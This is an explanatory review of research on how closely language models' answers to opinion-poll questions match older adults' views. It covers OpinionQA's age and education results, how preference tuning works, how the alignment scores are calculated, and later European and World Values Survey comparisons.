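# Underrepresentation of Older Adults' Opinions in Preference-Tuned Language Models

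## How a language model's opinions are compared with people's

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and people ask them questions that have no correct answer, such as whether a decline in organised religion is good or bad for society. Researchers have compared the models' answers with opinion polls to see whose views they resemble. In some of these comparisons, the answers matched the views of older adults (people aged 65 and over) less closely than those of younger adults.

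In the best-known comparison, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a test for language models, from 1,498 American poll questions. They listed people aged 65 and over among the groups that every model they tested represented poorly. They also noted that almost nobody of that age had worked as a rater for an influential early OpenAI model, comparing or scoring answers to produce training data. The raters' youth has become the usual explanation for the mismatch.

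A model's "opinions" here are the ways its answers lean, whether or not the model believes anything. Santurkar and colleagues treat those answers as reflecting the people who helped make the model.

### From base model to preference tuning

Training starts with a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Given a stretch of that text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which only continues text. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about governors, gambling legislation and the position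 of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answered the same words with two sentences about Bush and the dates of his presidency.

Preference tuning is a large part of that further training. It trains a model to produce the answers that raters, or some stand-in for them, prefer. The standard account of the steps is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

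OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing examples of good replies to about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text that a user gives the model). Ordinary next-token training on these examples made GPT-3 more likely to reply to a prompt.

Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

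Forty people cannot rank everything a model might write, so the team trained a second network, called the reward model, on the pairs of answers those people had compared. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, and training pushes the preferred answer's number above the other's. The usual formula, Bradley–Terry, converts the difference between the two numbers into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other.

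In the last step, optimisation, the language model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this step, with no human labels. They also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model moved away from the version trained on example answers, because strong enough optimisation produces answers that the reward model scores far too high.

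Nearly half of the prompts in the comparison data asked for a piece of writing, and most of the others asked for facts, ideas, chat or a rewrite. Few concerned politics, values or other contentious topics. So if preference tuning shifts a model's answers to poll questions, the shift is probably largely a by-product of judgments about other things. Those judgments also depended on the rater. Two raters agreed about 73% of the time, and most comparisons went to only one rater to save money.

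Developers have since changed their training methods. Direct preference optimisation, which Türkoğlu (2026) explains for engineers in *Large Language Models*, trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Preference tuning is also now one of several training stages. Lambert places it between training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a computer can check, as in mathematics.

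More important for the question of age, many of the judgments no longer come from people. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs about a dollar or more, while a judgment from another AI model costs less than a cent, though companies still prize human data. The openly published recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a ready-made reward model in its preference stage and collects no new human ratings. This makes the "rater pool", meaning all the raters whose judgments went into a given model or dataset, hard to define for recent models. Some of those raters may have done their rating years earlier, for a different developer.

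### Putting a survey question to a model

Existing polls provide clear multiple-choice questions and answers from thousands of people of known age. Santurkar and colleagues took their questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 people whom Pew recruits from randomly chosen addresses. They sorted respondents into four age bands: 18–29, 30–49, 50–64, and 65 and over. A band's opinion distribution on a question is the share of the band that picks each answer, weighted to correct for groups the panel underrepresents.

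Researchers give the model the same question that people answered, with the options as a lettered list. One of Pew's questions asks how much people trust their spouse or partner to handle money responsibly, and the options are A, "a great deal", B, "a fair amount", C, "not much", D, "not at all", and E for a refusal. The prompt stops where the letter should come. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers can read the probability of each letter directly instead of asking the question repeatedly. Suppose A has a probability of 0.48, B has 0.16, and C and D have 0.08 each, for a total of 0.80. The remaining 0.20 is the probability of a refusal or of tokens that are not answers. Dividing each letter's probability by 0.80 gives the model's opinion distribution, which is 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The researchers compared refusals separately because a refusal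 has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

The procedure has some weaknesses. The answer letters may hold only a modest part of the total probability, especially in base models. Companies also reveal only the most probable tokens, so a letter can be missing, and the researcher must then estimate its probability. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) still relies on the top 20 tokens. Models can also favour an option because of its position among the answers. Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options to check for this and report that their results held.

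*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) uses a different method to put European survey questions to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers asked each question 20 times, extracted a number from each reply, and kept the most common answer. This works on any chatbot, but the main results reduce each model's distribution of answers to a single one. Models also refused to answer some questions, with refusals ranging from about 1% of replies for one model to about 21% for another. The score measures how far the model's single answer lies from each respondent's, so a score of 0.7 is not comparable with a 0.7 in OpinionQA.

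Researchers can also ask the model to state the percentage for each answer. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses this method on the grounds that token probabilities are usually far more concentrated on a few answers than human opinion is.

The method of comparison can reverse a conclusion about whether tuning makes a model more or less representative, so any such claim should specify the task. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of three models on 59 Pew questions about the economy. The base versions came closer to the real distributions in every condition when the models replied in free text as individual respondents, but the tuned versions were mostly closer when the models estimated the percentages directly.

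Most age comparisons use a model's default answers, which it gives when the prompt doesn't say who is answering. The alternative is steering, where the prompt asks the model to answer as a member of a particular group, for example by telling it to pretend to be a Democrat.

### The alignment score

To compare a model's opinion distribution with a group's, Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. Picture each distribution as a heap of earth spread over the answers, which stand in their natural order one step apart. The distance W is the least work that turns one heap into the other, where work means the share of earth moved times the number of steps it travels. For a question with N options, leaving out the refusal, the score is

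1 − W / (N − 1)

and the alignment score is the average of this over all questions. The divisor N − 1 is the longest possible journey, from the first option to the last, so the score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is a perfect match.

The researchers use this measure because it takes the order of the options into account. If every older adult answered "a great deal", a model with all its probability on "a fair amount" would score 0.67, and a model with all of it on "not at all" would score 0. Simpler measures of distance would treat those two models as equally wrong. Some questions list an option such as "neither" last, but it doesn't belong at the end of the scale, so the researchers place it in the middle.

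Now an invented case. Older adults split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% over four ordered options, and a model puts everything on the first. To turn the model's heap into theirs, 30% of the earth has to move one step, 15% two steps and 5% three steps:

0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.75

With four options N − 1 is 3, so the score is 1 − 0.75/3, which is also 0.75.

The model gave the answer that older adults give most often, but it scored 0.75 out of 1 because its answers did not vary as theirs do. A model that puts 25% on every option also scores exactly 0.75 on this question. On a single question, then, a model that always gives the group's most common answer can get the same score as one that answers at random.

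The age gap is the alignment score for the youngest adult group minus the score for the oldest. Suppose that adults under 30 split 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% on the same question. The model that puts all its probability on the first option scores 0.80 with them and 0.75 with older adults, so the age gap is 0.05 even though both groups favour the same answer. (The gaps in OpinionQA are smaller, all under 0.03.) To tell whether an age gap reflects disagreement about the leading answer, one has to look at the distributions themselves.

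No single distribution can match both Democrats and Republicans on guns, so a score below 1 is not a fault in itself. Santurkar and colleagues offer their test as a way to examine models and warn developers against simply maximising the score. They also leave open whether a lean in multiple-choice answers carries over to ordinary conversation, where most people would encounter it.

### Opinions, stereotypes and service

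A model can fail older people in ways that no alignment score measures, and public discussion of "ageist AI" tends to conflate these failures.

*Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined stereotyping in 594 short stories written by three models. The prompts asked for stories on everyday subjects such as online banking, about "an older adult", "a younger adult" or just "a person". When the prompt gave no age, the protagonist was typically a younger adult. Stories about older adults focused on loss and familiar routine, and younger characters often came to the rescue. Some of the kindest stories presented an older person's success as a surprise, which researchers call benevolent ageism, meaning warmth that assumes older people are incapable.

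*AI avoids sexism, but still discriminates based on age*, from the Open University of Catalonia, describes a similar result from interviews with five chatbots. The chatbots would not guess the sex of a heavy Instagram or TikTok user, but they readily guessed that this user was younger than someone who follows political debates on Facebook.

Neither study measured whether a model's views resemble those of older people, and a model with similar views could still stereotype them. UOC also reports that, in a separate project in Spain, adults in general tend to agree with stereotypes about older people's digital skills. If older adults share that belief, a model that matched their survey answers perfectly would score 1 while repeating the stereotype.

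A model can help an older person fix a printer even if its answers on immigration are very different from theirs, so usefulness and similarity of opinion have to be measured separately. In *Helping the Helper* (2026), 34 people aged 63 to 91 rated AI-written solutions to technology problems. In 81.6% of responses they said they could follow the solution, and in another 13.1% they said "maybe". That is a decent result for technical support, but it doesn't show whether the model's opinions match theirs.

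Whether older adults' opinions are underrepresented depends only on how closely a model's opinions match theirs. The first question is whether there is an age gap in that match, and the second is whether preference tuning creates or widens it. Only a comparison of base and tuned models can answer the second question, because raters cannot have caused a gap that existed before tuning. In OpinionQA, the gap is wider in the base models than in OpenAI's tuned ones.

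If tuning does contribute, it is still hard to tell whose influence is responsible. Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a policy brief on the OpinionQA work, names internet users who write the training text, crowd workers who give feedback, and developers who decide how to collect data and train. InstructGPT's raters, for example, followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers, asked those researchers questions in a shared chat room, and ranked answers to prompts that came largely from OpenAI's customers. An answer that sounds like a young person's might reflect a young rater's opinions, the instructions that rater was following, or text the base model was trained on before anyone rated its answers.

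## What the OpinionQA results show about age

The claim that language models reflect older adults' opinions poorly goes back largely to one set of results. Santurkar and colleagues put the OpinionQA questions to nine models, six from OpenAI and three from AI21 Labs, all long superseded. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives January 4, 2024 as the shutdown date for all six of its models. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI recommended in place of the tuned ones, also had a shutdown date, in September 2026. The results concern only a few early models, and only newer surveys can show whether the same holds for current ones.

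The 15 polls cover subjects including guns, driverless cars, trust in scientists, race, family life and what America will be like in 2050. Each poll supplied 67 to 139 questions and had about 2,500 to 10,200 respondents. The researchers changed the wording as little as they could, but they rewrote questions that referred to an earlier one and dropped questions whose wording depended on a person's previous answer.

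OpinionQA then divides the respondents into 60 groups by 12 traits, including age, income, education, religion and party. Each person appears under every trait, so a widowed 70-year-old Catholic counts among the widowed, the Catholics and the older adults.

Four of the nine are base models: OpenAI's ada and davinci, and AI21's j1-grande and j1-jumbo. Santurkar and colleagues class the other five as tuned with human feedback, though the companies' methods varied. The names of OpenAI's four tuned models begin with "text-", and AI21's only tuned model is j1-grande-v2-beta.

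None of the nine models matched the American public well. Most agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. All 60 human groups in the study, including older adults, were closer to the whole population in their opinions than any model was.

### Scores by age

The table below gives each model's alignment score with the four age bands when the prompt contains only the question. The last column is the age gap (the youngest band's score minus the oldest band's).

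| Model | Type | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | base | 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.028 |
| text-ada-001 | tuned | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.000 |
| davinci | base | 0.795 | 0.791 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.025 |
| text-davinci-001 | tuned | 0.714 | 0.715 | 0.711 | 0.707 | 0.007 |
| text-davinci-002 | tuned | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.758 | 0.752 | 0.012 |
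| text-davinci-003 | tuned | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.698 | 0.002 |
| j1-jumbo | base | 0.818 | 0.814 | 0.809 | 0.792 | 0.026 |
| j1-grande | base | 0.815 | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.024 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | tuned | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.029 |

In the base models, the score falls with each older age band, and most of the fall is between the last two bands. For davinci, it drops by 0.010 from the youngest band to people aged 50 to 64, and by another 0.015 from that group to older adults.

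OpenAI's tuned models have much smaller gaps, from 0.000 to 0.012. text-davinci-003 scored 0.700 with adults under 30 and 0.698 with older adults, and it matched adults aged 50 to 64 worst. For AI21's pair, the gap instead grew from 0.024 before tuning to 0.029 after.

The gap is smaller in OpenAI's tuned models because their scores fall more for younger adults than for older adults. From davinci to text-davinci-003, the score drops by 0.095 for adults under 30 and by 0.072 for older adults. Between the two ada models, the drops are 0.124 and 0.096. In AI21's pair, the drops are much smaller, and the score falls more for older adults (0.012) than for younger adults (0.007).

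Santurkar and colleagues list people aged 65 and over among the groups with low scores in every model. This description fits the base models and AI21's tuned model. It fits text-davinci-003 less well, because that model matched everyone else about as poorly as it matched older adults.

Even the larger gaps are modest. On a question with four ordered answers, a gap of 0.025 means that matching older adults would take the equivalent of moving an extra 7.5% of the model's probability by one step, say from "a great deal" to "a fair amount", compared with matching young adults. For text-davinci-003's gap of 0.002, the equivalent is 0.6%.

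### Income and education

Tuning coincided with a change in which groups the models matched best, and the change is clear in education and income. The next table compares the highest and lowest groups on each scale. A positive difference means the model matched the more educated or richer group better.

| Model | Less than high school | Postgraduate | Difference | Under $30,000 | $100,000 or more | Difference |
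|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0.801 | 0.775 | −0.026 | 0.801 | 0.777 | −0.024 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.714 | 0.712 | −0.002 | 0.716 | 0.710 | −0.006 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.750 | 0.766 | +0.016 | 0.758 | 0.764 | +0.006 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.684 | 0.716 | +0.032 | 0.692 | 0.708 | +0.016 |
| j1-grande | 0.827 | 0.788 | −0.039 | 0.825 | 0.794 | −0.031 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.812 | 0.789 | −0.023 | 0.813 | 0.790 | −0.023 |

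Of the six education groups, davinci best matches people who have not finished high school and is furthest from people with postgraduate degrees. The order reverses in text-davinci-003. Davinci's score also falls with each step up the five income brackets, while text-davinci-003's rises.

The drift toward educated people is relative, because text-davinci-003 scores lower for postgraduates too, by 0.059, compared with 0.117 for people without a high school diploma. The decline is similarly uneven across political groups. Between the two models, the score drops from 0.768 to 0.711 for very liberal respondents and from 0.772 to 0.661 for very conservative ones.

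The data show a drift toward educated and wealthy groups. For age, Santurkar and colleagues report low scores for people aged 65 and over across models, but their table shows that the gap did not generally widen after tuning. In OpenAI's models, alignment fell for all age groups, and it fell most for young people.

Besides older adults, Santurkar and colleagues name widowed people and people who often attend religious services as poorly represented. davinci scored 0.018 lower with widowed people than with people who had never married, but for text-davinci-003 the difference was only 0.005. The gap by religious attendance was instead larger for text-davinci-003, which matched people who attend more than once a week worse than people who never attend (0.689 and 0.700), while davinci matched the two groups about equally well (0.784 and 0.782).

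Older Americans are on average more conservative, so it is a little puzzling that a model could move toward liberals and graduates without moving away from older adults. The published tables cannot explain this because they report results for one trait at a time. They don't show, for example, whether tuning affected the model's match with older graduates and older non-graduates differently.

### Why the scores fell

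For text-davinci-003, the main reason seems to be that it put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer for most questions. People disagree even within one party or age band, so a model that almost always gives the same answer to a question cannot match any group's spread of opinion.

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer scores lower when a group's opinions are spread out, even if that answer is the group's most common one. If opinions are spread out in every age band, the model's score will be lower with all of them.

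Santurkar and colleagues tested whether text-davinci-003 gives the most common answer of some group. They took the answers of liberals, moderates and conservatives on contentious topics and sharpened each distribution until nearly all of it sat on the most common answer. The model's answers were close to the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates. Approval of Joe Biden in its answers, for example, was above 99%, which the researchers describe as almost a caricature of liberal opinion. The model would look highly representative of Democrats if only the most common answers were compared, although real Democrats hold more varied views.

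"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" reports this check for political groups but not for age. The age gap of 0.002 for text-davinci-003 is calculated from full answer distributions, so the model might still pick young people's most common answer more often than older people's.

An average over 1,498 questions can also hide differences that cancel out. If a model's answers are closer to young people's on half of the questions and closer to older adults' on the other half, its age gap will be near zero. Something like this happens with politics, where text-davinci-003 leans liberal overall but matches conservatives better on religion. The researchers broke down the best-matched groups by topic for ideology, education and income, but not for age.

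Near-certainty doesn't explain all of the low scores. text-ada-001 and text-davinci-001 scored about as low as text-davinci-003, but Santurkar and colleagues say that only text-davinci-003 collapses onto one group's most common answers. They offer no separate explanation for the other two models' scores.

Tuning brought some of OpenAI's models closer to human respondents in how often they refused to answer, but the alignment score leaves out refusals. Human respondents refused about 1.5% of the time. Untuned davinci assigned about 14% of its probability to the refusal option, while the three tuned davinci models assigned it between 2% and 4%.

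### How much the model pairs can show

davinci and text-davinci-003 differ in more than preference tuning, because text-davinci-003 was developed from a different model. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI made text-davinci-001 by training davinci on answers written by people and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. It used the same method to make text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, whose training data included billions of lines of computer code. text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002, and the only one of the three that OpenAI trained with a reward model.

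OpinionQA has no scores for code-davinci-002, so any difference between davinci and text-davinci-003 could come from the tuning, the change of starting model, or both. This applies to both age and education. On the shared starting model, davinci's lean toward the least educated shrank with tuning from 0.026 to 0.002. The lean reversed only in the two later models.

AI21's tuned model is a version of j1-grande and has the same size. But Santurkar and colleagues, who had to rely on the companies' incomplete descriptions of their models, warn that j1-grande may itself have had some training to follow instructions.

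Two of the model comparisons have fewer confounding differences. davinci and text-davinci-001 share a starting model, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 differ mainly in the reward-model step. The researchers also repeated the test with different prompts, so readers can see which age gaps are stable. In one version, they shuffled the answer options. In another, which used 500 of the more divisive questions, they first gave the model an instruction and a dummy question and answer to show the format.

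| Model | Age gap, usual prompt | Age gap, options shuffled | Age gap, format example added |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.019 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| j1-grande | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.023 |

The near-zero gap for text-davinci-003 depends on the order of the answer options. When the options are shuffled, the gap is 0.017, and older adults become the worst-matched age band in all nine models. So it would be wrong to say that tuning removed the gap. The shuffled results for age are mislabeled "Income" in the paper.

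Tuning didn't consistently widen the age gap either. Between davinci and text-davinci-001, the gap narrows under all three prompts. Between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, it narrows under two prompts, by only 0.002 when the options are shuffled, and widens slightly under the third. If the reward-model step had pulled the model toward young people's opinions, the gap should have widened consistently between these two models. AI21's gap widens under all three prompts, though by just 0.001 when the options are shuffled.

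The education result is more robust. When the answer options are shuffled, davinci still matches the least educated group better than postgraduates, by 0.026, while text-davinci-003 matches postgraduates better than the least educated group, by 0.039.

All of these age gaps are small, and the tables give no margins of error, so differences of a few thousandths are best ignored.

The survey data also has limits. All the respondents are American, and Santurkar and colleagues note that Pew's panel has had trouble with people giving answers they think will look good. There is a separate dispute over whether the score treats age groups fairly.

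### How two findings became one

Santurkar and colleagues report two findings that are easy to confuse. Older adults have low scores across all nine models, tuned or not. OpenAI's tuned models also match different groups than the base models do.

In the abstract of the conference version, Santurkar and colleagues use one sentence to mention both the left-leaning tendencies of some tuned models and the groups that current models reflect poorly, such as people aged 65 and over. They do something similar in the main text, where they compare the groups that OpenAI's tuned models match best with the company's raters, who were mostly young and had degrees. They then discuss the low scores for older adults and note that almost none of the raters were that old.

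In their policy brief for a general audience, Santurkar and colleagues place the findings even closer together. They list older adults among the groups that models represent especially badly, then report in the next sentence that models tuned with human feedback matched the public less well than models without it. Both statements are accurate, but their placement could lead readers to conclude that human feedback made the models worse for older people in particular, which neither the paper nor the brief states outright.

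The paper's introduction also says that steering resolves none of these representation problems, but the steering experiment included no age groups.

OpinionQA's only evidence for the stronger claim comes from AI21's pair of models, the one pair in which the age gap widened. Santurkar and colleagues single out AI21's tuned model for behaving much like the base models. Tuning seems to have changed OpenAI's models most, and with the usual prompt, those tuned models show a smaller age gap than either of OpenAI's base models.

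## What later surveys show, up to 2026

OpinionQA covers one country and nine early models. Researchers have since given newer models other surveys, and their results on age differ. In a 2024 study, six models leaned toward younger people's values, most clearly in the United States. In a 2026 study of ten commercial models in Europe, the age pattern differed from model to model.

### A lean toward younger people in 2024

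Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, used the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which covers about 94,000 people worldwide. They kept 249 questions in 13 categories, including religious, ethical and economic values, migration, corruption, security, science and technology, political participation, and happiness and well-being. They sorted respondents into six age bands, from 18–24 to 65 and over.

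The six models tested, all now old, were two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B, FLAN-T5-XXL and FLAN-UL2. Each model answered every question in eight differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the answers. The answers differed across prompts on 56.3% of the questions, but the differences were mostly small. On 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on a single option or the ones next to it.

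Liu and colleagues then measured how far each model was from each age band, one category at a time:

1. They wrote each group's average answers as a list of numbers, with one number per question. Six age bands in 62 countries gave 372 lists, and the model's own answers made one more.
2. They put the answers on a common scale and reduced each list to three numbers with principal component analysis, a method that replaces many related answers with a few combined scores.
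3. They calculated the straight-line distance between the model's three numbers and those of each age band in a given country.
4. They ranked the six bands from nearest (1) to farthest (6) and fitted a straight line through the ranks.

The slope of that line is their measure of age bias. It is +1 if the model gets farther away with each older age band, −1 if it gets closer with each older band, and near 0 if there is no order.

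Ranking discards the size of the differences. If a model's distances from the six age bands were 5.00, 5.01, 5.02, 5.03, 5.04 and 5.05, the slope would be +1, the same as for distances of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A steep slope may therefore reflect a trivial difference, and a slope cannot be converted into an age gap like those in OpinionQA. Liu and colleagues accept this limit and show a question on which ChatGPT's answer is far from every age group's. They claim only that the models lean toward younger people, not that the models resemble them.

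In the United States and China, the models' answers were closer to those of younger people in most categories. This tendency was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria, and Liu and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

They name happiness and well-being as an exception. For five of the six models, the American slope in that category differs significantly from zero, which suggests a lean toward older people. But the category includes questions about the respondent's own life, such as how happy they are. A model has no such experience to draw on, and if it gives cheerful answers, it will match whichever age group reports the most happiness.

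The same problem affects one of the strongest results. Of the 78 American slopes (13 categories for six models), 46 differ from zero at a lenient 10% threshold, compared with about eight expected by chance. Only two categories pass this threshold for all six models. One is security, which includes a question about how secure people feel these days. The other is ethical values, which is better evidence about opinions because it includes questions such as whether abortion is ever justifiable. Attitudes to science and technology pass for only one model. Each test also uses only six ranks, so it ignores sampling error in the survey and the models' sensitivity to wording.

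### No common age pattern in 2026

In the largest recent test, Wightman and colleagues compared ten models with 50,116 people aged 15 and over who took the eleventh European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The models were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, two DeepSeek models, Mistral Large, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at two levels of reasoning effort.

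The 47 questions cover trust, climate change, income inequality, gender equality and the rights of gay and lesbian people, among other subjects. In 21 of them, respondents read a short description of a person, such as someone who finds tradition important, and say how much that person is like them.

The models' overall scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, so the researchers looked at deviations. For each group, they subtracted each model's average score with everyone from its average score with the group, then averaged the differences over the ten models. A negative deviation means that the models match the group less well than they match the population. When the researchers simulated changes in the models' answers, the overall scores moved considerably but the deviations stayed stable, so the comparisons between groups are more reliable than the scores.

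Wightman and colleagues grouped people by generation instead of using a cut-off at age 65. On average, the models matched the youngest and oldest generations worse than the population as a whole. But the patterns differed considerably between models, and they conclude that how well young or old people are matched depends mainly on the model. If older people were at a general disadvantage, the match should have declined from younger to older generations in most models.

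The paper shows the size of the age pattern only in charts, but the average spread between generations must be smaller than 0.051. That is the spread for religious denomination, the widest of any trait apart from country.

The main analysis may have hidden part of an age difference by leaving out eight questions that at least one model refused to answer all 20 times. They include where respondents place themselves between left and right, and how often they think women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Older and younger people may well disagree more on such questions than on whether it is important to be loyal to friends.

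### Age compared with class, religion and country

Several other traits had clear patterns in the same European data.

| Trait | Better-matched group | Worse-matched group | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.0896 |
| Religious denomination | Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| Feeling about household income | Most comfortable | Least comfortable | 0.0385 |
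| Gender | Women | Men | 0.0095 |
| Generation | Varies by model | Varies by model | Below 0.051 |

The models' match also improved with education, with a noticeable jump between master's degrees and doctorates. White-collar workers matched the models better than other workers, and unemployed people tended to match them worse. Less religious people matched them better than religious people. Wightman and colleagues suspect that questions on gender equality and same-sex couples account for some of this difference, because most of the models either refuse those questions or answer in favour of equal rights.

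Of the two patterns in OpinionQA, the later tuned models' lean toward educated and well-off people has recurred more consistently than the low scores for older adults.

Country made more difference than any of these traits. When Wightman and colleagues tried to predict each respondent's score for a given model, country alone explained 7.3% of the variation for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. All 15 social traits together, including generation, explained about as much as country or less. Country and traits combined explained between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7).

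Differences in education, religion, age and other traits explain little of the gaps between countries. When the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of these traits, the countries' scores remained almost as far apart as before.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports a similar pattern, using the same alignment score as OpinionQA but different questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with people in the United States and 0.786 with people in Egypt. The difference of 0.11 is more than three times the widest age gap in OpinionQA.

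### Separating age from what goes with it

Older Europeans have less schooling on average than younger ones, are more religious and are far more likely to be widowed. Since the models match the opinions of religious and less educated people less well, an age gap could appear even if age itself made no difference. Older Europeans also tend to be more interested in politics, and the models match the opinions of politically interested people better, which could hide an age gap.

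The usual remedy is a regression that includes all the traits at once. Its coefficient for age estimates how much an older and a younger person's scores would differ if they had the same religion, schooling, income and so on. Wightman and colleagues fitted such regressions, with generation as a set of separate categories so the model could capture a pattern in which both the young and the old score low. But because they wanted to compare the influence of country with that of social traits in general, they report how much variation the traits explain together and give no coefficient for age. Their results therefore don't show how much of the generation pattern would remain among people with the same religion and schooling.

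Two features of the data would complicate such an estimate. Widowhood is not among the 15 traits, so its influence would be mixed with that of age. One of the traits is a person's main activity, which includes retirement as an answer, and retirement overlaps so much with old age that a regression has trouble separating their effects.

Besides simple regressions, the study used boosted trees, which can detect effects specific to combinations of traits, such as being both old and devout. This hardly improved the predictions for nine of the ten models. So there is little sign of a large group, such as older religious people in villages, whose opinions the models match much worse than the group's separate traits would suggest.

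Liu and colleagues do not isolate the effect of age either, because they compare age bands within a country without adjusting for anything else. The reweighting that Wightman and colleagues used for countries would also work for age. Researchers could give more weight to older people who have degrees or no religion until the old and the young had the same mix of traits, and then compare their scores.

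The unadjusted gap is the right figure for judging whether older adults are underrepresented. If a model's answers are far from an older woman's views because she is devout, they are still far from her views. The adjusted gap matters for explaining the cause and choosing a remedy. If the gap vanished among people of equal religiosity, adding more older people to the training process would help only if they included religious ones.

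A single survey also cannot separate the effects of being old from those of having been born in the 1940s. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* compared models' answers with responses to 75 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022, and found that the models were closest to the most recent responses. If older people keep some of the opinions that were common when they were younger, a model that matches recent opinion could seem to favour the young. The study did not test this link.

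Time spent online is also related to age. In the European data, the models best matched people who spend the most time online and people who spend the least. Wightman and colleagues suggest that heavy users may have written more of the text that models learn from. That doesn't explain the good match with people who are hardly ever online, many of whom are presumably older, and the researchers say only that it could be worth exploring. The survey doesn't record time online for 22.5% of respondents. If most of them rarely use the internet, the "least time" group may be missing people who belong in it.

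### Related tests

Some recent studies report results by age but don't measure how closely a model's default answers match those of each age group. Two of these studies assign the model a persona.

*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used data from the International Social Survey Programme, which runs surveys in more than 30 countries. It gave models a real respondent's profile, including age, sex, education and religion, and asked them to choose the answers that person had given. The best models were right about 39% of the time, compared with 22% for random guessing. The models did better for older people on questions about the role of government and about social networks. Accuracy was 37.5% for people aged 56–65 and 37.9% for those aged 66 and over, higher than for some younger groups, such as 18–25 and 36–45.

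This is the opposite of the usual result, but it concerns a different ability. A model can imitate older people fairly well when given a person's age and still give answers far from theirs when no age is given. Accuracy also depends on how much a group's members agree, because individual answers are easier to predict in a like-minded group.

Two of three models did worse for older people in a test on loneliness. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) used survey data from France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. In all four countries, adults aged 18–34 were lonelier than those aged 65 and over, by 0.89 to 1.30 points on a scale from 3 to 9. The study then asked the models to answer as a person of a given country and age group.

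Mistral Small 4 incorrectly portrayed older adults as lonelier than younger adults in France, Italy and Poland, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in Italy and Poland. Both models' answers for younger adults were within about half a point of the real average, but they overstated older adults' loneliness by roughly 0.6 to 2.0 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked the two age groups correctly in every country but understated loneliness in both.

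Li and colleagues note that the errors fit the stereotype of the lonely old person, but their experiment cannot show that a stereotype caused them. A lack of information doesn't seem to fully explain the errors. When they asked GPT-5.6 Terra to estimate the distribution of loneliness scores in each age group, instead of playing a respondent, the age difference in its estimates was within 0.04 points of the real one in France and Italy.

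*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) examines the use of a language model to recommend a party to voters. Compared with the party they had actually voted for, older people gained more from the recommendation than younger people. Compared with an expert-designed model's recommendation, the language model was slightly more likely to give older voters a worse choice. This second effect is very weak, since age and the other traits together explained only about 1% of the variation.

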